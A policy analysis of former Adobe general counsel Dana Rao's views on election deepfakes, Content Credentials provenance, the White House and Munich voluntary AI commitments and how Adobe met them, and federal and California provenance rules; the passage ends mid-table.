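# Dana Rao on Election Deepfakes, Industry Accords and Government Policy

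## Who is Dana Rao, and what did he think deepfakes do to elections?

Dana Rao is a lawyer who was general counsel of Adobe, the company that makes Photoshop, from June 2018 to September 2024. Before that, he spent 11 years at Microsoft and six running intellectual property and litigation at Adobe, according to Adobe's biographical page, *Dana Rao*. He later took on cybersecurity too, and became chief trust officer. By December 2023 about 700 people worked under him, he told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in an interview reproduced in AIPressRoom's *Adobe general counsel Dana Rao on AI*. When he left, he wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted a break and more time with his family, according to Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief*. Gloria Chen, Adobe's chief people officer, filled in until Adobe named Louise Pentland chief legal officer in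 May 2025. Rao appears to have said nothing in public about deepfakes or elections since he left. The last post Adobe lists under his name is dated 9 May 2024.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that it convincingly shows something that did not happen. Rao was Adobe's most prominent voice on the subject. The company was in an awkward position. It had led an industry effort since 2019 to show the public where pictures come from, but it also sold the world's best-known photo editor and, in March 2023, launched an AI image generator called Firefly. During Rao's tenure, Adobe joined two sets of voluntary promises, one at the White House and one in Munich, and Rao asked several governments for new laws.

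### Deceived first, then unable to believe

Rao gave the fullest version of his argument in March 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The transcript is titled *We Hold These Truths*. He began by saying that people tend to believe what they see and hear more than what they read. Years of scam emails have taught them some suspicion of text, he said, but pictures and voices carry an emotional force that is harder to resist. His examples included a chief executive's cloned voice ordering a money transfer, fake audio of President Biden worrying about the banks during the Silicon Valley Bank crisis, and fake images of Donald Trump's arrest.

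Rao said the problem was "twofold". Deepfakes fool people, and people who have been fooled stop believing anything they see or hear online, including what is true. He called this second part the critical one. People in a democracy then cannot agree on whether a war, a wildfire or a protest happened, so they cannot usefully debate what to do.

For deepfakes to deceive voters, someone has to make a fake, and enough voters have to see it and believe it. Disbelief requires only that voters think fakes are common, and news coverage alone may convince them of that. Disbelief leads voters to dismiss true information, such as a genuine recording of a candidate, whereas deception leads them to act on false information.

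At the same event, Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that authenticates images, described a related danger known as the "liar's dividend", which is the gain a dishonest person makes from public doubt. Ibrahim had worked on Syria at the State Department, and he recalled officials in the UN Security Council dismissing real footage from the war as fake. Rao made the broader claim that the doubt does damage even when nobody sets out to exploit it.

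Rao had held this view since at least October 2020, well before image generators were in general use. He said then that if manipulated images became common, people "will not believe the lies nor the truth" (Vanian, 2020, *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes*, Fortune). In the *Decoder* interview, he used the war between Israel and Hamas as his example and said, "It's the doubt that is more dangerous than the deepfake." In January 2024 he told Fortune that "people are going to doubt everything" (Jones, 2024, *Adobe says its war on deepfakes*).

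Over those years Rao mostly made his warning more urgent, and once he gave it a date. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2023, in an interview that the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, that without common standards people would believe nothing they saw or heard in two or three years, "maybe even by 2024 elections". The forecast is loose, but it allows some comparison with what followed.

### Why Adobe gave up on a detector

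Adobe's first idea, in about 2019, was software that would detect whether an image was a deepfake. Rao asked the company's image scientists about it. He told the Journal that such a tool would have to be right about 99% of the time before the public trusted it, and that Adobe saw accuracy closer to 60%. He didn't describe the test behind the 60% figure in either interview, and the figure is now too old to show how accurate current detectors are.

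Some arithmetic (not Rao's) shows why a detector has to be so accurate. Suppose that one image in a hundred is fake, and that a detector is right 60% of the time on both fake and genuine images. Given 10,000 images, it flags 60 of the 100 fakes and 3,960 of the 9,900 genuine images, so fewer than two flags in a hundred are correct. At 99% accuracy, it flags 99 fakes and 99 genuine images, so only half its flags are correct. Rao's main fear was that people would stop believing real photographs, and a tool that casts doubt on thousands of them would do more harm than good.

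Rao had two further objections to detection. The first was that makers of deepfakes keep improving their methods to get past the best detectors. He called this an "arms race" in 2020 and "frankly, insoluble" by April 2023, in an interview with Barrett (2023), in *How Adobe plans to help you spot a deepfake*. The second was that detection comes too late, since millions of people may have seen and believed a lie before anyone labels it. This objection seems weaker to us than the others in principle, because a platform could run a detector when a user uploads a file, before anybody else sees it. But it fairly describes how fact-checking of viral fakes usually goes.

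At the CSIS event, Matt Turek, then deputy director of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, argued for layering the two methods rather than choosing between them. His programmes combined many detectors looking for different kinds of evidence, so that a forger would have to fool all of them, and he saw a record of origin as one more barrier. We think this is the stronger position, because Rao's case shows that the public should not rely on a single detector's verdict, but not that detectors are useless to a newsroom or a platform.

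Adobe tried to help honest people prove what was true rather than catch lies. Its approach relied on provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. Forgers will not supply an honest record, but Rao said at CSIS that once important news routinely carried provenance, people should not believe a message from the president that came without it. The scheme therefore works against fakes only indirectly, and only if honest publishers use it so widely that a missing record is a reason for suspicion.

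### How Content Credentials work

Three names recur in Rao's statements. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe co-founded in 2019 and runs, is a membership group that promotes provenance and gives away open-source software for it. Its membership grew from over 900 in March 2023 to more than 3,000 by April 2024. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, is a much smaller standards body that writes the technical specification, first released in December 2021. Content Credentials are the signed provenance information that users encounter attached to a media file.

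When a news photographer takes a picture of a campaign rally, a camera that supports the standard can record who took it, when and where. Photoshop then adds any edits to that record, even a change of lighting or the removal of a blemish. The photographer chooses whether to switch the feature on, and can leave out a name while keeping the place, time and edits. Rao said Adobe included that option for people who might face reprisals. Firefly, however, automatically attaches a credential stating that AI generated the image.

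When the photographer exports the picture, the software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents, and signs both the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later repaints part of the crowd or changes the date, a newly calculated hash won't match the signed one, and the check fails. Andy Parsons, who ran the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, called this "tamper evident" in written evidence to the US Senate (Parsons, 2023, in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

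On a supporting website, the photograph appears with a small "CR" symbol. Readers can click it to open a panel of basic details, such as who created the photograph and whether generative AI was used. For more detail, they can upload the file to Verify, a free Adobe website, and compare the published version with the original.

Signing exposes changes to the record, but it cannot prevent someone from removing the record. Taking a screenshot removes it, and some platforms strip it from uploaded files. Parsons described two ways to recover it. The standard allows an invisible watermark in the picture, which can point to the original credential after the attached copy is gone. Verify can also match a stripped image against credentials stored in the cloud, but only if the creator stored them there. Both methods depend on the reader choosing to check, and someone scrolling past a stripped image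 sees no symbol and has no reason to think there ever was one.

### What a credential proves

A valid credential shows only that a certain signer attached this record to this file and that nobody has altered either since. The record's initial accuracy depends on the signer and the tools. Jones reported that critics said bad actors could still manipulate the data to make an AI image look real, and that an artist complained that a credential had wrongly labeled a picture as AI-made.

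Even an accurate record does not establish whether a picture is truthful, and neither does the presence or absence of an "AI" label. A photographer can stage a scene, or put a false caption under a real one, and still validly sign the result. At the CSIS event, Parsons described how Rolling Stone had used the technology on a photograph from the Bosnian war. He said it proved what the image was and who was responsible for it, but "not necessarily what's depicted". In his Senate evidence, he gave the reverse case. A candidate who really did shake hands with voters might use AI to clear a distracting background, and the picture would still be honest about the handshake.

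Rao overstated what Content Credentials can do in an April 2024 post for BSA, the software industry's trade association. He looked forward to people finding the credentials everywhere and being able to "know instantly" whether something online was real or fake. Five months earlier, Parsons had accurately told senators that viewers would see the context and decide for themselves, and that neither technology companies nor governments would be arbiters of truth.

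We don't want to overstate the contrast between the two men. Parsons also spoke in his evidence of a need to "distinguish fact from fiction", and Rao usually took the more careful line himself. He told the Journal that the viewer always decides, and on *Decoder* he compared credentials to a "dial of trust" that the photographer turns up by disclosing more. The April sentence comes from a short promotional post. But the slip is risky to pass on to voters, because people who learn to read the symbol as "real" become easier to mislead with a signed picture of a staged event.

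### What happened in 2024

Adobe's own evidence for the fear is a survey it commissioned and published in September 2024, the month Rao left. The research firm Advanis collected 2,002 responses from American adults in August. Adobe (2024) reported that 94% of respondents were concerned that misinformation would affect the presidential election, 44% said election misinformation had misled them in the previous three months, and 74% had doubted photos or videos on reputable news sites. Some 78% thought they would trust official election content more if it came with details of its origin.

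The last two figures fit Rao's account and Adobe's remedy very well, which is one reason to treat them with caution. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. The 44% is self-reported and covers all kinds of misinformation, most of which may have had nothing to do with AI. The 74% includes both people who once hesitated over a photograph and people who no longer believe any. Rao was urging the public to be more sceptical of pictures, and the survey results do not distinguish the scepticism he recommended from the disbelief he feared.

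Counts of actual deepfakes suggest a smaller problem than Rao warned of, at least where deception is concerned. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide during 2024. They found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and they estimated that content similar to the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

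Britain's Alan Turing Institute reached a similar view. Its researchers found just 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election of July 2024, and 11 more in that summer's French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The American presidential race had far more, but the institute called the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a review by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The institute told the British Parliament that AI content had not meaningfully affected results in 2024 because there was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed it often already agreed with its message.

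American reporting supports the first reason. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact, for its article *Not the AI election*, that two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, did not need AI to spread. The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The same article quoted a researcher, Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing misleading impressions of candidates. That harm is real, but it differs from the one Rao described, in which a convincing fake changes what people take to be fact.

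These counts are limited evidence about votes, because a database of known cases omits those nobody noticed, and a tally does not show how many undecided voters saw each item. Finding no measurable effect on a result also does not prove that there was none. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, explained that the Turing researchers wanted platforms to open their data on harmful disinformation campaigns to outsiders. Without such data, nobody outside the companies can say much about exposure. Still, if deepfakes had moved large numbers of votes in 2024, we would expect some trace of it in this work. The work covers only 2024, so it cannot settle whether deception is rare in later elections, such as the US midterms of November 2026.

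Rao cared most about trust, which counts of viral fakes barely measure. Even if few fakes go viral, the public could stop believing anything, because people can lose confidence by hearing about deepfakes without ever seeing one. The Turing researchers found no measurable effect on the American result, but they feared that AI threats, and the hype around them, were eroding trust, as the technology news site DIGIT reported. A longer Knight Institute paper, *Don't Panic Yet*, likewise warns that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it.

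Rao was among those giving the warnings, so if warnings produce part of the doubt, some of the harm he described could come from speeches like his own. Finding out would require asking random samples of people the same questions about trust over several years, ideally alongside experiments that separate the effect of seeing a deepfake from that of being warned about one. Adobe's release includes an earlier comparison for only one of its figures, the 48% of respondents who had stopped or cut back their use of a particular social media platform because of misinformation. Adobe describes this as a 23% increase since March. But the figure concerns misinformation in general, and people who leave a platform they distrust may still believe what they see elsewhere.

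## What did Adobe promise in Washington and Munich, and what came of it?

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the Biden administration received eight voluntary promises about safety from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe joined on 12 September, along with Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

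According to the White House fact sheet for the September round, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief could copy) and to help outsiders find and report flaws. They also promised to develop "robust technical mechanisms" that let users know when AI made something, and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research social risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

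The promise to mark AI-made content matters most for a maker of image tools. Its full wording allows "provenance and/or watermarking systems", so Adobe could meet it with Content Credentials, without adding a watermark that would survive a screenshot. The promise to test is less relevant to an image generator because most of the dangers it lists, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, come from other kinds of AI. It does also cover misuse and harm to society. The fact sheet does not mention elections.

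The commitments also applied only to future models. In July, they covered models more advanced than the industry's best at the time, which for images was OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the threshold for the September group to each company's own most advanced model. This meant the commitments would cover the next model even from a company behind the leaders, but read literally, they left out the version of Firefly that Adobe was already selling.

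Rao welcomed the commitments mainly as a way to bring other companies along. "We need that momentum from the White House," he said in Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge*, after noting that Adobe had worked on responsible AI for four years. A week later, in *Why AI?*, an article for the trade association BSA, he called the commitments "a strong foundation" for developing AI responsibly. He did not name anything that Adobe would do differently in either article. *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Adobe also used the day it signed to promote its proposed law against AI impersonation of artists.

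Adobe had little to change in how it marked AI-generated content. Firefly already attached Content Credentials automatically, as Rao (2023) explained in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, his written answers after a Senate hearing that July.

### The Munich accord

Elections became the explicit subject on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and defence leaders. The launch announcement, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists 20 signatories to the AI Elections Accord. Five were social media companies: Meta, TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X. Nine others developed or sold AI: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM, Stability AI, Inflection AI and ElevenLabs. The rest were Adobe, Truepic, Nota, the chip designer Arm and the security firms Trend Micro and McAfee. The number of signatories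 later rose to 27. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was not among the original 20.

The companies agreed on a definition of "Deceptive AI Election Content". The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) limits the term to convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

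This covers less than the problem Rao usually described. It would normally exclude a fake picture of a war or a wildfire, even if the picture inflamed a campaign. It would also exclude a forgery made by hand in Photoshop, although the signatories acknowledged that such "cheapfakes" could serve the same purposes. They also excluded models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

The signatories made eight commitments that ran only "through 2024". According to the launch announcement, they applied "where they are relevant" to each company's services, but it did not specify who would decide which were relevant. Adobe runs no major social network, so it could reasonably treat two of the eight as largely other companies' work.

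| Commitment | Where Adobe stood when it signed |
|---|---|
| Develop technology to reduce the risk, such as signed provenance data or watermarks | Firefly already attached Content Credentials |
| Assess AI models for election risks | Relevant to Firefly |
| Try to detect deceptive election content on the company's own platforms | Mainly a job for social networks |
| Try to deal appropriately with the content it detects | Mainly a job for social networks |
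| Share good practice and tools across the industry | Adobe already worked with others through the Content Authenticity Initiative and C2PA |
| Tell the public how the company is addressing the problem | Adobe already publicised its provenance work |
| Keep working with civil society groups and academics | Both already belonged to the Content Authenticity Initiative |
| Support public awareness | Rao called for media-literacy campaigns at the launch |

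Rao's launch statement fitted this division of labour. "Transparency builds trust," he said, and he described the accord as an effort to build the infrastructure to give people context about what they see. He also wanted media-literacy campaigns so that "people know they can't trust everything they see and hear online" and know which tools can help. But if those warnings spread faster than the tools, they could deepen the general disbelief he feared. He did not mention detecting or removing deepfakes, or testing the models that make them.

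### The case against voluntary promises

Neither set of promises carried a penalty for breaking them, and much of the Munich wording is loose. Companies committed to "seeking to" detect deceptive content and "working toward" attaching provenance data "as appropriate". A company could make a modest effort, achieve little and still truthfully say it had kept its word.

In their Associated Press report *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord "largely symbolic". They noted that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes, and suggested that the vagueness had probably helped attract such a varied group. In 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and objected that they included no way to measure progress. The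 consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the accord, but its vice president Lisa Gilbert said in the group's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* that self-policing was not enough.

Responding for the signatories, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the AP that no single technology company, government or civil society group could deal with the technology alone. He added that each company rightly had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant as a "straitjacket".

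Clegg was right about the need to cooperate, because a credential attached by Adobe's Firefly does little for voters if the social network where they see the picture strips it out. But that need didn't justify going without checks. Companies with different content policies could still have published the same few figures, such as how many images they labelled, and let an outsider verify them.

The better defence is that nothing stronger was available. Congress had passed no law on AI in political campaigns, and a binding agreement might have attracted far fewer companies. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2024, later took a similar view. In March 2026 he wrote to Adobe and 16 other companies that voluntary efforts, including C2PA and the Munich accord, were imperfect and no substitute for federal legislation. But together with a patchwork of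 state laws, they were "some of the only meaningful interventions" before that year's midterms, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026).

### What Adobe reported

Adobe reported on its own work in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), which covers February to September of that year. It said it had released an open-source video player that displays Content Credentials, worked with the American party conventions to attach credentials to official campaign material, and supported a media-literacy curriculum for students. It also cited a C2PA working group on threats and harms, led by a civil society organisation.

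These are real actions, and the convention work applied Adobe's technology directly to an election. But Adobe did not report how many campaign items carried credentials or how many voters opened one. It also did not mention assessing Firefly for election risks, the commitment most relevant to whether Adobe's own product could make a deepfake.

The only figure Adobe gave was the membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it said it had helped grow to more than 3,300 since signing the accord. Membership was more than 2,500 in March 2024, according to a case study Adobe wrote for the Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that develops AI guidelines, so it grew by about 800 in six months. It had grown by about 1,000 in the eight months or so before that, from the more than 1,500 that Rao reported in his written answers to the Senate in the summer of 2023. These figures are rounded,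 but they show no sign that the accord sped up recruitment.

The accord may have helped more with distribution, which Adobe could not arrange alone. LinkedIn reported in the same update that it now put a "Cr" icon on images and videos carrying C2PA data, and said it did so to further the accord's goals. Meta joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024. Both companies might have acted anyway, but Rao had hoped outside pressure would produce steps like these.

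### What outsiders found

On 14 May 2024, while the campaigns were still under way, Warner had sent each of the companies nine questions asking for more detail and given them ten days to answer. In his letter to Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024), he asked how Adobe attached credentials to media made with its products, and whether its licences required other companies that built on those products to do the same. He also asked how Adobe had worked with candidates and election officials, and how a victim of impersonation could report misuse of Adobe's AI.

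Adobe was one of 20 companies that replied, while four did not. Senator Mark Warner judged the companies as a group in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), which his office published that August, and did not single out Adobe. He welcomed their policies and testing but found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" on enforcement. He said few gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. With less than 100 days until the presidential election, he was also deeply concerned that the industry lacked a robust, standard way to share information about harmful content.

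The fullest review of the accord is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It drew on the progress updates, the replies to Warner, and answers to questions that the center sent all 27 signatories in December 2024. Only 12 companies answered those questions. For each of the eight commitments, reviewers rated a company's accounts of its work as showing that it had met, partly met or not met the promise, and kept its best rating.

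According to the methods appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers did not check the companies' claims against outside evidence, and they counted silence as a promise not met. A good rating therefore shows that a company described enough specific actions, not that the actions worked, and a bad rating may mean only that the company didn't respond.

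Adobe filed a progress update and replied to Warner, but it is not among the six companies the Brennan Center praised for answering all three requests, so it probably did not answer the center's own questions. The company-by-company ratings from the Brennan Center (2025) appear to show that Adobe met four commitments, partly met three, and did not meet one, the assessment of AI models. That would match the gap in Adobe's progress update.

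Wang and colleagues examined the White House commitments instead and applied a stricter standard of evidence. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for documents each company had made public before the end of 2024 that showed it had met them. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

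Adobe satisfied 11 of the 30 indicators, or 37%, against an average of 53%. Only Apple, which had signed ten months later, scored lower. Adobe's results differed sharply from one promise to another:

| White House commitment | Adobe's score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 100% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 50% |
| Public reporting on its systems | 43% |
| Using AI on major social problems | 33% |
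| Sharing information about risks | 25% |
| Research on social risks | 25% |
| Testing for dangerous uses | 0% |
| Security of model weights | 0% |

Adobe's full score for marking AI content doesn't set it apart much, because 14 of the 16 companies got one. Several, including Anthropic, got it automatically because they made no image or audio models. Adobe earned its score with Content Credentials on Firefly and a public tool for checking them. But the researchers gave credit for having such a system and did not measure how often a credential was still attached when a voter saw the image.

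Wang and colleagues gave Adobe a zero for internal testing because, although it did test Firefly, they could not tell which risks the tests covered. Adobe also paid outside researchers who reported flaws in Firefly, but got a zero for external testing because the team did not count this as an organised programme. With a point for each, Adobe would have scored 13 of 30, or 43%, still below average. It also got a zero for protecting model weights, on which the team found no relevant evidence. Adobe may well protect them, since companies have good reason to keep security arrangements private and had not promised to publish them.

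Even so, the zero for testing is the most troubling result for a company whose general counsel warned so often about deepfakes. Adobe could have published a summary of how easily Firefly produces a false image of a candidate, and what it had done about that, without helping forgers much. The researchers found no public safety evaluation of Firefly, and on social risks they found nothing specific beyond concern about deepfakes in Adobe's material on provenance. Outsiders could therefore check how Adobe labels AI images, but not how well it prevents harmful ones.

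Both reviews support the conclusion that Adobe largely kept the promises that matched its existing business, but there is much weaker public evidence that it kept the others. Adobe's good marks on provenance are not evidence that the pledges changed its behaviour, because Firefly carried credentials before Adobe signed any of the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report within about six months what they had done on each promise and whether they had changed what they were doing because of it.

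### The 2026 accord

The Trump administration has since tried a voluntary agreement with outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Adobe did not sign. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

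The 2026 accord's outside auditors and firm dates improve on both agreements that Adobe joined. The Brennan Center had recommended a stronger form of independent audit for any future elections accord, in which companies would pay into a common fund and a board of independent experts would supervise the auditors. Under the 2026 accord, each company hires its own auditors, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The accord also covers the safety of advanced AI models, not the labelling of election media. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

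## What provenance rules did Rao want, and what became of them?

Adobe made Content Credentials optional for photographers, but Rao did not want to rely on goodwill for their adoption. From March 2023 he asked governments for provenance laws, and his requests became more specific over the next few months.

In his CSIS speech that March, Rao said every democracy should set a transparency requirement for media shared online, but he did not say who would have to comply or what they would have to do. He noted that European lawmakers were considering provenance rules for social media platforms, as was India.

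In July he took the request to a Senate hearing on AI and copyright. In *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) urged Congress to put provenance requirements into AI legislation for "everyone that makes, uses, and distributes content". Read literally, that includes photographers, newspapers and social networks. It is also hard to reconcile with Adobe's own design, which lets photographers decide whether to sign. Rao separately asked Congress to make platforms keep attributions so that artists would get credit.

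Rao set out his rule most clearly in his written answers to Senator Thom Tillis after the hearing. He wanted Congress to require any product or platform that receives content with provenance metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) to preserve and display it. The duty would apply only once somebody had chosen to sign the content. In the same answers, he said that AI regulation should concentrate on high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs and health, to avoid slowing innovation. He made no such distinction for provenance, so his rule would protect the metadata on a holiday photo as well as on a campaign advertisement.

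Adobe's election-specific requests came from Rao's colleague Andy Parsons and from company filings. In the *Written Statement of Andy Parsons* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that November, Parsons proposed that Congress require campaigns to attach Content Credentials to their online communications and require platforms to keep those credentials with the content wherever it went. He also wanted the House and Senate to sign their own material, and federal agencies to publish guidance for state and local election officials. Adobe had already proposed the first two measures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance.

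### Why the scheme needs platforms to keep the data

Suppose a campaign photographer takes a genuine picture of a candidate visiting a flooded town. The campaign signs it and posts it on a social network, whose software shrinks the file and discards the metadata. A voter then sees the picture without a provenance symbol.

Rao's advice about unmarked presidential messages was "you shouldn't believe it". A voter who applies that advice to the candidate's picture will reject a real photograph, even though the campaign did everything Adobe asked. A forged picture of the candidate on a beach during the flood would also arrive without a symbol, so the voter can't tell the two apart. If the platform had kept and shown the credential, the voter could have seen that the real photograph came from the campaign.

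The advice works only if most genuine pictures are signed and reach voters with their credentials intact. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter sees 1,000 pictures, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and no forger signs anything. If platforms strip every credential, a voter who rejects unmarked pictures rejects all 900 genuine ones. If half the genuine pictures arrive with credentials intact, the voter still rejects 450 of them, and fakes make up only 18% of the rejected pictures. If 90% do, the voter rejects 90 genuine pictures and 100 fakes. An unmarked picture is more likely to be fake than genuine only when the share reaches about that level.

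The remaining 90 pictures would come disproportionately from people who cannot sign or are afraid to. Beth Van Schaack, then the US ambassador-at-large for global criminal justice, warned at the CSIS event that not everyone has a phone that can handle sophisticated encryption, and that any system had to work for people with simpler technology. Parsons acknowledged that some creators would leave off a credential because they feared reprisals or wanted to stay anonymous. If a bystander uses an old phone to film officials turning voters away from a polling station, the officials could cite the missing credential to dismiss the video.

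Rao's examples were a president's message, a chief executive's voicemail and a video from a relative. For the first two, the advice is sensible once the technology is in place, because the White House or a company can sign everything it issues. Parsons went further and wanted people to expect provenance on important news and factual events before believing them. That could do real harm, because much of the evidence of such events comes from strangers with phones.

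Platforms were still failing to pass provenance information on to viewers in October 2025. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description they had to open. One video is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the test involved an AI label rather than a signed news photograph. But some of the platforms belonged to companies that had publicly backed the standard, which suggests that joining C2PA or signing a pledge did not reliably get the information to viewers.

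### What happened in Washington

In July 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to make clear that the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content from candidates. Adobe's comment that October went well beyond the question the FEC was considering and asked for Content Credentials, or similar technology, on all federal campaign materials and advertising.

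On 19 September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule. In its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the commission reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers the specified fraud by any means, including AI, so it would apply the statute case by case. It also adopted an interpretive rule to the same effect by five votes to one, with Vice Chair Ellen Weintraub opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

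The statute covers little of what worried Rao. It bars candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent or another party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* confirms that the commission's actions did not require additional disclaimers on political advertising. They did not require provenance data either.

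The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, also argued in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* that Congress had not given the commission power over deceptive campaign content in general, that the commission lacked technical expertise, and that it had seen too little AI in federal campaigns to base a rule on. He thought a ban would probably violate the First Amendment. As a further reason not to regulate, he quoted Adobe's comment and cited the growth of the Content Authenticity Initiative as evidence that industry was already acting voluntarily, though Adobe had described its progress while asking for a mandate.

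His strongest argument is about legal authority, and it applies to Adobe's proposal too. A ban on impersonating opponents is a weak legal basis for making every campaign attach metadata to authentic photographs. His free-speech argument is weaker against Adobe's proposal because he was objecting to a ban on content. Adobe was asking for a form of disclosure, and he cited the Supreme Court's view that disclosure restricts speech less than broader regulation does.

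The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, got as far as formally proposing a rule in July 2024, on a 3–2 party-line vote. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule would have required radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content, announce it on air if so, and record it in their public files. Radio Ink's *Adobe Advocates For FCC AI Ad Disclosure Rule, With A Catch* (2024) reported that Adobe supported the plan in written comments and in meetings with two commissioners' staff, and urged the agency to build Content Credentials into it.

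This was an odd way to get what Adobe wanted. Audiences would have learned only that an advertisement used AI, and Parsons had told senators eight months earlier that such a label would not help people decide what to trust. The rule would also have applied to broadcasters, although the problem of provenance data being stripped was on social networks.

Brendan Carr, the commission's senior Republican, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) that the FCC was changing the rules for political speech at "the eleventh hour", and said the proposal echoed an initiative backed by the Democratic National Committee. He became chairman in January 2025. The Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads*, written during the 2026 campaign, says the efforts of both commissions and of Congress "did not lead to national rules". ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political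 robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the FCC was weighing a request to loosen its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI briefly offered another route to provenance rules. Under the order, the Commerce Department would study the available techniques, and the White House budget office would then issue guidance to agencies. This was a slower process than Parsons implied in praising the order for requiring federal agencies to use provenance to label their own content. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

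The COPIED Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in July 2024, was the closest match in Congress to the preservation duty Rao wanted. It would have barred people from removing provenance information. The bill expired with that Congress, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

### California's version

States have done far more, though mostly by requiring visible disclaimers. More than 30 had laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and Colorado and Washington also required labels in an advertisement's metadata. California has come closest to what Rao asked for.

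Adobe's first chance to get provenance rules in California was AB 3211, a 2024 bill that would have required AI companies to mark their output and large social platforms to show labels that users could click. Adobe, OpenAI and Microsoft publicly supported it in August 2024, according to Jackson's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* (2024). PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024) says the companies had earlier called the bill "unworkable", but Vielma (2024) attributes that criticism to a trade group representing Adobe and Microsoft, so it may not have been Adobe's own position. The bill died in the state Senate without a final vote.

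Another bill, SB 942, became law that September as the California AI Transparency Act. It covered companies that make AI generators but not social networks. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, which delayed the original duties by seven months and added new ones for platforms and camera makers.

| In force from | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
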